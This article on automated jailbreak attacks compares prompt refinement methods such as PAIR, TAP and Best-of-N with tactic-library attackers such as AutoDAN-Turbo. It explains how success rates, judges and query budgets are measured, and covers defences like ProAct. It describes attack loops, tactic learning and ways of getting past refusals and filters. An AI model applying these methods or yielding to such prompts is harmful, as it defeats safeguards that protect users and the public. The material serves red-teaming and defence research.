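# Jailbreaking language models: learning tactics that work across goals versus refining prompts for one goal

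## Goals, tactics and prompts: the background

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its training or safeguards were meant to prevent. People wrote the early ones by hand and shared them on social media after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers have since automated the work by using one language model to write prompts that attack another, which lets them try far more prompts than a human tester could. Developers run the same kind of attack on their own products as part of red teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do.

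An automated attacker can improve by learning general tactics that carry over from one harmful request to the next, or by rewording a single request until the target model complies. The difference matters to defenders because a reworded prompt that works once may exploit a weakness specific to that wording, while a tactic that works on many requests probably reflects a gap in the target's training.

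### Refusals and filters

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, divide defences into those that change the model and those that developers build around it. Refusal training belongs to the first group. The developer rewards the model for complying with acceptable requests and declining harmful ones, so the model learns a boundary between the two. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that this boundary is brittle. They asked OpenAI's model o3 for the same technical information about pyrotechnics in two phrasings, one slightly more suspicious than the other. o3 answered the less suspicious version in full and refused the other. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the reward on the reply instead of on whether the request was acceptable. The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe reply earns nothing however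 useful it is, while a general answer without operational detail can still earn something.

Filters are separate classifiers that monitor the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic runs a detector that uses little compute on the model's internal activations during every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a stronger stage, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic tests such filters against universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work on most goals in a domain.

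### The loop, with a harmless example

Suppose a bookshop trains its chat assistant never to give away the ending of a novel. To find out how well the training works, a tester sets up a test with three parts. The attacker, a model, writes a message. The target, here the bookshop's assistant, replies. The judge, a model or a person, scores how much of the ending the reply gave away. The attacker receives the score and tries again until the judge reports a success or the query budget (the number of calls to the target allowed per goal) runs out.

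*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as a search for a prompt P for which JUDGE(LLM(P), G) is true, where G is the goal. The judge compares the model's reply with the goal, no matter how much the prompt differs from that goal.

The goal is one specific request, such as asking how a particular novel ends. A tactic is a general way of presenting such requests. In the bookshop, one tactic would be to pose as a reader who has already finished the book. The prompt is the exact text the target receives, and in this example it would name the novel and include the claim to have finished it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack as a transformation τ that turns a plain request P into a new prompt τ(P), so a prompt is a tactic applied to a goal. In practice, a tactic leaves most of the wording open,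 so one tactic and one goal allow many prompts.

This makes a refusal hard to interpret. The tactic may be wrong because the bookshop trained its assistant against that pose, or the tactic may be sound but the wording poor because the message contained the word "spoiler", which the assistant has learned to react to. The attacker can check the wording by rephrasing the message for the same novel, and check the tactic by trying the pose on other novels.

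Luck complicates both tests because most deployed models sample their replies with some randomness. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, 100 times each and without a jailbreak, to the small open model Llama 2-7B. By the strictest of their three judging methods, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer. An informal check by hand found about 42%. An attacker that keeps notes can therefore record a tactic as effective when the harmful reply was due to chance.

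### Two memory rules

The two kinds of learning come down to what the attacker keeps when the goal changes.

- Tactic learning: keep the tactic, and the record of how well it worked, for use on later goals. After four crime novels the attacker might hold the note that posing as a finished reader worked on three, and it opens the fifth with that pose.
- Prompt refinement: keep the prompts, replies and scores only while working on the current goal, use them to reword the next attempt, and throw them away when the goal changes. The fifth novel starts from nothing, as the first did.

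Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally*, named the pair tactic-wise and prompt-wise learning and built both into one agent, GALA.

Building a tactic library (a stored, growing collection of tactics with their records) takes queries up front, and the library saves queries only if the same tactics work on later goals. Refinement needs its full set of queries for every goal. A fair test of a library needs held-out goals, meaning goals that weren't used to build it. It also needs a measure of success that means the same thing for both kinds of attacker, and the usual measure often means something different for each.

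### Attack success rate

Let zᵢₜ be 1 if the judge passes the t-th attempt at goal i and 0 if it does not, and let n be the number of goals. The attack success rate is

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₜ zᵢₜ

where the maximum runs over all attempts at goal i. ASR@k counts only the first k:

ASR@k = (1/n) · Σᵢ max(zᵢ₁, …, zᵢₖ)

Despite its name, this is a share of goals, and a goal counts as soon as one attempt succeeds. Take five novels and three attempts at each, with a judge that gives 1 for a refusal and 5 for the whole ending:

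| Novel | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If only a score of 5 counts as success, the first attempt succeeds only on novel A, so ASR@1 is 1/5, or 20%. Within three attempts, the attack also succeeds on B and D, so ASR@3 is 3/5, or 60%. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists another measure in use, the average over all attempts, which is 4/15 here, or 27%. A paper could report any of the three as its "attack success rate".

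The chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of attempts, k, even if the attack itself doesn't improve. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which Nguyen and colleagues work out at about 60% for 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of 89% for one method against 31% for another, in which the first figure was based on the best of 392 replies per goal and the second on a single reply. They also sampled 50 replies to each unmodified request from Llama 2 7B, at a high randomness setting, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, with a somewhat different judge. A tactic tested at a large k ought to do better than repeating the unmodified request.

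By contrast, some researchers count a success only if it repeats. *The Great Pretender* (2026) evaluates each prompt several times and shows that the success rate can drop sharply as the number of evaluations rises from one to ten, because prompts that passed by chance are excluded. This stricter test is arguably better for building a tactic library, since a prompt that worked once by luck contains nothing worth storing.

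### Judges and thresholds

If a score of 3, a broad hint at the ending, counts as success in the table, ASR@1 doubles to 40% and ASR@3 rises to 80% for the same fifteen replies. The difference can be larger in real experiments. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts only a 5 out of 5 as success. One of its tactics, tried on 67 goals against the model GLM 5.2, had an ASR of 3.0%, but 57 of the 67 replies scored 3 or 4. With a threshold of 3, the ASR would have been 88%.

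Judges also differ in what they look for. Keyword matching, the oldest automatic method, counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Nguyen and colleagues used it to score an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, and found a 96.0% success rate across three models. When a judge model scored the content of the same attack's replies, the rate was 2.7%, moving the attack from first of eight to last. Nguyen and colleagues also read the 50 final replies from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

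Judge errors bias the rate in a way that a short formula captures. If α is the true success rate on single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge passes and FPR the share of failures that it passes by mistake. Chao and colleagues measured both against the majority vote of three experts. A keyword judge wrongly passed 64.2% of failures and missed 9.1% of successes; the model Llama-3-70B, with a suitable prompt, wrongly passed 11.6% and missed 5.5%. Carry those error rates over to an attack that truly succeeds 10% of the time, and the first judge would report 67% and the second 20%. Repeated attempts make matters worse. Even the better judge, if its errors fell independently, would pass at least one of ten failed attempts on 71% of goals.

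Newer judges do better, though how much better depends on the replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled data. On a set of 400 replies, the best judge was JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, but this result deserves some caution because its developers also built the set. HarmBench's classifier reached 88.3%, compared with 78.3% in the JailbreakBench test two years earlier. On a harder set without outright refusals, about a third of the successes that JailbreakBench's judging method reported were false.

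### Four sets of goals

Most of the experiments in this field draw their goals from four collections.

- AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is a list of harmful instructions, 520 in the version that later papers use.
- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only, with an official split into 100 for tuning and 410 for testing.
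- JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours in ten categories, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic to catch models that refuse too much.
- StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 forbidden questions in six categories, along with a scoring rule: (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2, with both qualities on a scale from 0 to 1.

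The collections overlap. In JailbreakBench, 18% of the behaviours come from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Within AdvBench, Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for the same kind of weapon instructions among the 520 prompts. An attacker that learns tactics on one of those 24 and succeeds on another has hardly been tested on a new goal, and JailbreakBench is only partly held out for an attacker that learned on AdvBench.

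### Why many goals might share a weakness

Learning tactics can help only if a model's safeguards fail for the same reasons across different goals. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) makes the classic argument that they do, tracing jailbreaks to two sources.

They call the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. A prompt can include an innocent-looking instruction that the model would break by refusing, so the model may answer an unsafe request. The second is "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and subjects than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests it never learned to refuse. If the bookshop wrote all its refusal examples in English, the assistant might refuse to reveal endings in English but reveal them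 in Finnish.

Neither source of weakness depends on the attacker's goal. A gap in a model's safety training for Finnish, for example, exposes the model to harmful requests of every kind, so we can expect one tactic to work for many goals.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attacks, most of them built on these two principles, on 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. They then tried the top three on 317 more requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the first set and 93% of the second against GPT-4, and on 81% and 87% against Anthropic's Claude v1.3. If the tactic had depended on the details of its original goals, its success rate should have dropped on the second set, but it fell by only one point against GPT-4 and rose against Claude.

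The researchers could not inspect the training of either model, so they confirmed their explanation only indirectly. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. Souly and colleagues later found that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse, so the reported success rates would probably fall under stricter grading. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two sources as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as poorly understood. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) interpret a small test on one open-weight model as support for mismatched generalization, but the test covers too few cases to be strong evidence.

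The 2023 results also show that developers can fix a shared weakness. One popular role-play attack worked on 75% of the first set against GPT-4 but on none of it against Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. That training blocked every role-play attack in the test, whatever the goal. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack still worked on Claude.

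## PAIR and TAP: refining a prompt until one goal succeeds

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is the standard example of prompt refinement. Chao, Robey and colleagues designed it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) as an alternative to GCG, an attack from the same year that searches for a string of meaningless characters to append to a request. GCG needs the target's weights and about 256,000 queries per goal. PAIR queries the target through the same text interface that customers use, writes its prompts in ordinary language, and often succeeds within twenty queries.

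### The PAIR loop

One round has five steps.

1. The attacker reads the goal and proposes a prompt. Its instructions describe one tactic and give a few examples.
2. The target receives the prompt by itself, without any of the earlier attempts, and replies.
3. The judge marks the reply as a success or a failure. After a success, PAIR returns the prompt and stops.
4. After a failure, the attacker gets the reply and the score, and explains what it should improve.
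5. The attacker rewrites the prompt in line with that explanation, and the loop goes back to step 2.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations per goal, each for at most three rounds, so each goal used at most 90 queries. They wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker, based on role play, logical appeal and appeal to authority. No information carries over between conversations or from one goal to the next, and every goal starts from the same three sets of instructions.

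On the 100 goals of JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded on 88% against the open model Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and 0% against Claude 2. Successful searches took 10.0 queries on average for Vicuna and 23.7 for GPT-4. These averages leave out the goals on which PAIR failed. If every failed search against GPT-4 used its full 90 queries, PAIR made about 121 queries in total for each goal it achieved.

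It's less clear how much of this came from the rewriting. When Chao and colleagues let conversations run for up to twelve rounds, a jailbreak was most likely to come on the first or second query. Beyond 50 rounds the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself, so they chose many short conversations over a few long ones. In a separate test on Vicuna, removing the explanation step lowered the success rate from 93% to 87%, while removing the examples from the attacker's instructions lowered it to 76%. The role-play instructions alone produced 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. So a good part of PAIR's performance came from tactics and examples that people had written before the first query.

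### TAP: branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turns PAIR's single line of rewrites into a tree. In each round of its method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker first writes four variations of every prompt kept so far. An evaluator model compares each variation with the goal and deletes any whose request no longer matches it. In the bookshop example, it would delete a message asking who wrote the novel, because the assistant would answer that without giving away the ending. This check uses no queries to the target, which never sees the deleted prompts.

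TAP sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as success. If no reply scores 10, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts, along with their conversation histories, and branches again, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no pruning.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared PAIR and TAP on 50 requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their success rates for PAIR differ from those above because they used different goals, a different attacker model and a different judge.

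| Target | PAIR, goals reached | PAIR, mean queries | TAP, goals reached | TAP, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

On the GPT models, TAP succeeded on more goals than PAIR with fewer queries, so its search was better. The Claude 3 Opus result is harder to interpret because TAP also used twice as many queries there.

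Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP's pruning and branching by removing one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without pruning, the success rate fell from 84% to 72% and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. They think the success rate fell because off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and push out the useful ones. Without branching, the success rate was only 48%, with a mean of 33.1 queries, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times per goal to make up for the smaller number of prompts. So choosing among several rewrites did better than restarting a single line of rewrites, at least on this one model and 50 goals.

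These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, ran PAIR and TAP against GPT-5 mini on four sets of goals, and neither had a success rate above 2% on any set.

### Best-of-N: what blind tries achieve

An attacker can also query a target repeatedly without learning from its replies. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the characters of a harmful request, keeping it readable, and sent the result to the target. If the judge reported a failure, they made a new set of random changes to the original request and tried again, up to N times.

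With N = 10,000, this succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had complied with only 0.6% of the unmodified requests when asked once. Hughes and colleagues checked flagged replies by hand but counted any relevant information as a success, even if incomplete. With 100 tries, the success rate was 50% for GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 500 tries, the random changes gave 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of resending the same text, depending on the model.

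The success rate followed a regular curve,

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted for each model. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −b. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates at 100 and 10,000 tries imply a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many tries divide −log(ASR) by about 1.9. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text. The predictions were too low for the models that ended up with the highest rates.

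A smooth curve like this can come from goals of unequal difficulty, even if the attack isn't improving. If each try at a goal has a fixed chance p of success, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. The attack succeeds on easy goals early and leaves the hard ones, so the average failure rate over many goals falls much more slowly than the rate for a single goal.

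Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, accepts this explanation but disputes that the result is a true power law. Biroli works with the failure rate, 1 − ASR, which is close to −log(ASR) once attacks succeed on most goals. If the difficulty of goals, measured as −log(p), follows a bell curve, the exponent grows roughly in proportion to log N at large N rather than staying constant. Biroli's model, fitted on up to 100 variations per prompt, predicted results at 10,000 variations on small open models. If it also holds for larger language models, forecasts with a fixed exponent will tend to understate how often an attacker succeeds after many attempts. Biroli excludes PAIR from the model because each PAIR prompt depends on the replies before it.

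Blind tries have limits. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that random character changes reached at most 3% of goals in 100 tries on three open models when the target used a defence of checking each request before answering.

### Measuring the gain from refinement

Any attacker with 90 queries gets 90 chances, whether or not it reads the replies. The gain from refinement at a budget of k queries is therefore the difference

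gain(k) = ASR@k with feedback − ASR@k without feedback

on the same goals, target and judge. PAIR's 48% on GPT-4 with up to 90 queries sounds like the product of clever rewriting, until one notices that random character changes reached 50% on GPT-4o with 100. The models, goals and judges differ, so this doesn't rank the two methods. But it does mean that PAIR's success rate alone is weak evidence that feedback helped.

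Best-of-N is probably too easy to beat as a control when the attacker model's instructions already include a good tactic. A stricter control would keep PAIR's attacker and instructions but withhold the history, so that each of the 90 prompts is a first attempt. Most PAIR successes come in the first two queries, which suggests that this control would do fairly well on weak targets.

Unequal budgets can change which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, using up to 25 replies per goal, with a fixed fictional template that used one reply. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to at most five replies, it trailed by 50 points. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the change in budget may not explain the whole reversal.

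### Refusals as feedback

Feedback helps even when an attempt fails. A refusal contains no harmful content, but the attacker can learn from it that the target recognised the request in its current form. An evasive or partial answer suggests that the prompt avoided a refusal but lost part of the goal. If the target refuses bad requests accurately, each refusal is a reliable signal for the next rewrite.

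Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect with PAIR and a filter on incoming prompts. They took 100 attacks that eventually succeeded and recorded the step at which each got through.

| Step | Succeeded so far | New at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 14% |
| 3 | 36% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 44% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% |

They conclude that the attacker used the filter's accurate early refusals to find prompts that eventually bypassed it. The final 100% is uninformative because the sample contained only successful attacks and there was no control group of blind retries.

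Still, I think the timing of the successes is informative.

If each blind retry succeeds with probability p, the chance that a goal first succeeds at step t is p(1 − p)^(t−1), which shrinks as t grows. Mixing easy and hard goals or dropping failed attacks doesn't change that. Blind retries should therefore produce fewer new successes at each step, but here the number jumped from 10 to 44 at step 4, so the later prompts must have been better than the earlier ones. The refusals may not have made them better, because an attacker that tries bolder ideas after a few rounds, whatever the feedback, would produce the same pattern. Giving a second group of attackers empty or random feedback would settle whether the refusals helped.

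ProAct, a defence built by Zhao and colleagues, gives the attacker false feedback. When the target refuses a request, a second model uses a short summary of the request to write a reply that looks like harmful compliance but contains nothing usable. A third model checks whether the fake is convincing and sends it back for revision if not. PAIR and TAP stop searching once the attacker's judge accepts a reply, so a successful fake leaves the attacker with a worthless answer and most of its budget unused.

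On HarmBench, with the open model Qwen2.5-32B as the target, ProAct reduced PAIR's success rate from 46% to 4% and TAP's from 67% to 12%. It was less effective against X-Teaming, which spreads its attack over a whole conversation, reducing its success rate from 99% to 64%. In a separate analysis across six targets, 73% to 81% of the successful defences against PAIR came from fooling the judge, which supports the proposed mechanism.

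All these attacks ran with their original settings, which is an obvious weakness of the evaluation. An attacker who knew about ProAct could check apparent successes with a better judge, or keep searching after the first one. The fake replies would then waste some of the attacker's queries without stopping the attack. ProAct also responds to every safety refusal, so if the target refused a harmless request by mistake, the user would receive something that looks like harmful content. Zhao and colleagues found no loss on a test of instruction following, but such tests contain few requests that a model would refuse.

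### Richer feedback from the judge

A single score gives the attacker little idea of what to fix. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, replaced it with a diagnosis. Their attack, JSB, uses a judge model called Jev that outputs probabilities instead of text. In one call, Jev estimates whether the reply engages with the request, and how relevant, specific and complete it is. JSB computes its main score as

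m = P(engages) · specificity

so a reply that agrees to help but stays vague scores low. The attacker receives this score on a scale from 1 to 10, with a sentence on the main weakness.

The attacker also uses the diagnosis to choose its next step. If the reply engages with the request and the score has improved, the attacker keeps its approach and works on specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. Otherwise it switches to another tactic from a short, fixed list written by people. When a search has used up the list, it restarts from the best point found by any of the six parallel searches. JSB is still prompt refinement because it carries nothing over to the next goal.

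With ten queries per goal, JSB succeeded on 84.4% of 100 AdvBench requests, averaged over five open models, compared with 72.6% for TAP and 58.8% for PAIR. Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to jailbreak, with success rates of 19% for JSB, 15% for TAP and 2% for PAIR. With only five queries, JSB reached 14% on that model, close to TAP's result with ten. When Tan and colleagues let JSB's search on the open models run until the score passed their default threshold, it succeeded on 87.8% of requests and took 8.9 queries on average. A stricter threshold raised the success rate to 90.6% and the average to 13.0 queries.

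It is uncertain how much of the saving comes from the feedback. JSB differs from TAP and PAIR in its judge, its rule for switching tactics and its restarts, and Tan and colleagues did not test these separately. They also used the first ten queries of longer runs, which may be unfair to PAIR because, if its 30 conversations advance together, the first ten queries contain no rewriting. One result fits the idea that better feedback makes the attacker's job easier. When Tan and colleagues replaced the attacker model with the weaker Vicuna-13B, JSB dropped from 86% to 78% on one target, while TAP dropped from 76% to 32%.

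Defenders can use the same judge, Jev, to filter the target's replies. On one open model, this filter cut the success rates of JSB, TAP and PAIR to between 1% and 4%. The drop for JSB is partly expected, because JSB searches for replies that Jev scores highly and the filter blocks those replies.

### What one success proves

When refinement succeeds, it proves that at least one prompt gets this target to fulfil this goal, which is enough to refute any claim by the developer that the target will never do so. It doesn't show that the prompt works reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful text prompts again, they got a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. A failed search proves even less, because a larger budget or a better attacker might have succeeded.

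One successful prompt also doesn't show whether the model is vulnerable to the tactic or only to the wording, and trying the prompt on other models doesn't settle that. Of 42 prompts that TAP found against GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, 6 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2. Mehrotra and colleagues tested each prompt only on the goal it was written for, so the results show that some models share weaknesses, but not whether the same tactics work for other goals.

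Testing this requires keeping the tactic fixed while changing the goal. PAIR's 82 role-play successes on Vicuna may have a shared cause, but PAIR doesn't use the pattern and treats all three tactics equally when it starts the next goal. Hughes and colleagues came closer to a direct test by building one prefix from AdvBench requests and putting it in front of every HarmBench request before making their random changes. The prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3% of the goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combined with random changes, it succeeded on 74% in 274 tries, while random changes alone had needed about 6,000 tries to do the same.

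## AutoDAN-Turbo: building a library of tactics from past attempts

PAIR and TAP start each goal with only their human-written instructions. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attacker that collects tactics in a library as it works and looks them up on later goals. The library starts empty, so every tactic in it comes from the system's own attempts unless a tester adds some by hand.

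### How a higher score becomes a tactic

Liu and colleagues define a tactic as text that raises the judge's score when added to a prompt. The system looks for tactics by comparing two attempts at the same goal. Suppose the first message to the bookshop's assistant is a direct question about how a novel ends, and it scores 1. The second adds that the reader has already finished the book, and it scores 6. Another model, the summarizer, compares the two attempts and describes what changed, giving the change a name and a short definition. Its prompt also includes the list of tactics already in the library and an instruction not to define the same one twice.

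The new entry contains the tactic's name and definition, the gain in score (5 in this case), and the full text of the better prompt as an example. The system files the entry under the target's reply to the worse prompt, stored as an embedding, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

This procedure can credit the wrong change, because two prompts usually differ in several ways and the summarizer has to infer which difference raised the score. The system doesn't test that inference by adding the tactic to other prompts before storing it. It also records the gain from a single pair of attempts and never lowers that number if the tactic fails later. Random variation is a smaller problem here than it would be against a deployed product, because Liu and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from replies.

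### Warm-up, lifelong learning and test

In the warm-up stage, the attacker tries each of 50 goals up to 150 times without tactics. The system then draws random pairs of attempts from the log, and the summarizer writes an entry if one scored higher than the other.

In the second stage, which Liu and colleagues call lifelong learning, the attacker works through the 400 text goals of HarmBench five times, now using the library. The system compares each attempt with the previous one and adds an entry when the score rises and the tactic is new. The attacker moves on from a goal when an attempt scores at least 8.5 on the ten-point scale or after 150 attempts.

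For the test, Liu and colleagues froze the library and ran one more round through HarmBench, again with up to 150 attempts per goal. The method involves a good deal of refinement, because the reply to each attempt determines which tactics the attacker receives for the next. But the attacker writes a new prompt from those tactics instead of editing the old one.

### Looking up tactics by the target's reply

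After a failed attempt, the system searches the library for stored replies that resemble the new one and keeps the tactics with the largest gains from among the closest matches. The reasoning is that similar refusals probably come from similar obstacles, whatever the goal. For example, the bookshop's assistant might refuse a question about a crime novel and a question about a romance in nearly the same words. The system would then retrieve a tactic that got past the first refusal when it encountered the second.

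If the best gain is above 5, the attacker must use the tactic that produced it. If it is between 2 and 5, the attacker receives every retrieved tactic in that range and may combine them. If it is below 2, the system lists the retrieved tactics as ineffective and asks for a new one.

The attacker needs a reply from the target model to search the library, so it writes its first prompt without the library's help. If that prompt succeeds, the success is not due to the library.

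### Results in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN-Turbo and earlier attacks on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and several versions of Llama. They gave every method the same total number of iterations. The strongest competitor was Rainbow Teaming, an attack that varies prompts using eight tactics chosen by its designers.

| Attack | Average HarmBench ASR | Average StrongREJECT score |
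|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama-3-70B as attacker | 57.7% | 0.25 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Gemma-7B as attacker | 56.4% | 0.24 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33.1% | 0.13 |
| TAP | 26.0% | 0.11 |
| PAIR | 22.8% | 0.09 |

The StrongREJECT scores, which measure how specific and convincing an answer is, look low compared with the success rates. If failed goals scored zero, the successful ones averaged between 0.39 and 0.43 for every method in the table. So the library seems to have increased the number of successes without noticeably improving the answers.

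Success rates also varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 88.5% of goals against GPT-4 Turbo with the larger attacker, and on 34.3% against Llama 2 7B. In a wider comparison on older models, it reached only 1.6% against Claude 2.1, slightly less than the 2.0% for sending the requests unmodified. The library is built from score increases, so the method can add little to it when a target resists almost every attempt.

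### Does the library deserve the credit?

The main results come from goals the system had already practised on for five rounds. Each library entry contains a full prompt, so the attacker could retrieve one that had worked on the same goal. The HarmBench scores therefore don't show whether the attacker succeeded with a general tactic or with a prompt it had already found for that goal.

In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues applied the library built on HarmBench to requests from four other collections. The success rate fell by less than 4%, which is good evidence that the system had not just memorised HarmBench. The goals were not entirely new, though, because one of the four collections was AdvBench, which was also the source of the 50 warm-up goals and has many near-duplicates.

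A small drop also doesn't prove that the library helped, because PAIR's success rate wouldn't fall on new goals either, unless they were harder. Measuring the library's contribution would require running the same attacker on the new goals with an empty library and the same 150 attempts, but that comparison is missing.

The tests on other models have the same gap but are still revealing. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 tactics with Llama 2 7B as both attacker and target. They then changed the target, the attacker or both, first with the library frozen and then with learning switched back on. These are some of the success rates:

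| Target | Llama 2 7B attacker, frozen | Llama 2 7B attacker, learning | Llama 3 70B attacker, frozen | Llama 3 70B attacker, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 27.3% | 33.4% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 39.2% | 57.0% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 41.4% | 41.2% | 61.3% | 62.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 48.0% | 48.2% | 64.4% | 65.9% |

The tactics remained usable on new targets. But with the original attacker, further learning added no tactics on any of the seven targets tested and barely changed the success rates. With other attackers, it expanded the library to between 23 and 35 tactics, which raised the success rate by 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points. Changing the attacker had a much larger effect. With the same frozen library, the success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 39.2% to 57.0% when Llama 3 70B wrote the prompts. Each tactic in the library is only a description and an example,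 and a stronger model is better at turning them into a prompt.

An independent comparison suggests that AutoDAN-Turbo's finished prompts, as opposed to its tactics, don't transfer especially well to other models. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran several attacks against four small open models and sent the resulting prompts to ten other models. AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts succeeded 51.3% of the time and TAP's 52.4%, while prompts based on five persuasion techniques from a human-compiled list succeeded 69.9% of the time. However, AutoDAN-Turbo had a smaller library than in the original experiments and couldn't look up new tactics after a refusal, so this test leaves out its main advantage.

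### When a library pays for itself

Let L be the number of queries needed to build a library, u the queries per goal once it exists, and r the queries per goal for refinement. After n goals, the library has cost L + un queries and refinement has cost rn. The two are equal when

n = L / (r − u)

As a made-up example, if a library takes 2,000 queries to build and reduces the queries needed per goal from 30 to 10, it makes up for those 2,000 queries after 100 goals. If u is as large as r, the library never makes up for the queries used to build it.

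For AutoDAN-Turbo, Liu and colleagues report an average of 6.7 queries per successful goal in the test stage, compared with 52.6 for PAIR and 51.7 for TAP. L is less certain. The limits on attempts allow 7,500 queries in the warm-up and 300,000 in the five rounds of learning, but attempts on many goals would have ended early. An appendix gives results for learning budgets of up to 50,000 queries, and at that budget the success rates match the main results on all seven targets it covers. So 50,000 queries, excluding the warm-up, is a reasonable low estimate for L, and 307,500 is the upper limit.

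The reported averages leave out failed goals, which matters because PAIR failed on most of them. If every failure used the full 150 queries, the cost per goal rises to about 69 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 126 for PAIR. This gives four rough estimates:

| Queries counted | L | r (PAIR) | u | Goals needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful goals only | 50,000 | 52.6 | 6.7 | about 1,090 |
| Successful goals only | 307,500 | 52.6 | 6.7 | about 6,710 |
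| All goals | 50,000 | 126.4 | 68.8 | about 870 |
| All goals | 307,500 | 126.4 | 68.8 | about 5,340 |

By any of these estimates, the library would not pay for itself in one pass through HarmBench's 400 goals against one target.

The formula counts every goal tried equally, even though AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds more than twice as often as PAIR. Dividing each method's queries per goal by its success rate gives about 122 queries per success for AutoDAN-Turbo and 555 for PAIR. At those rates, if building the library took 50,000 queries, AutoDAN-Turbo would make up for them after about 115 successes, or a little over 200 goals. This is probably the better comparison for a red team that wants as many working jailbreaks as possible.

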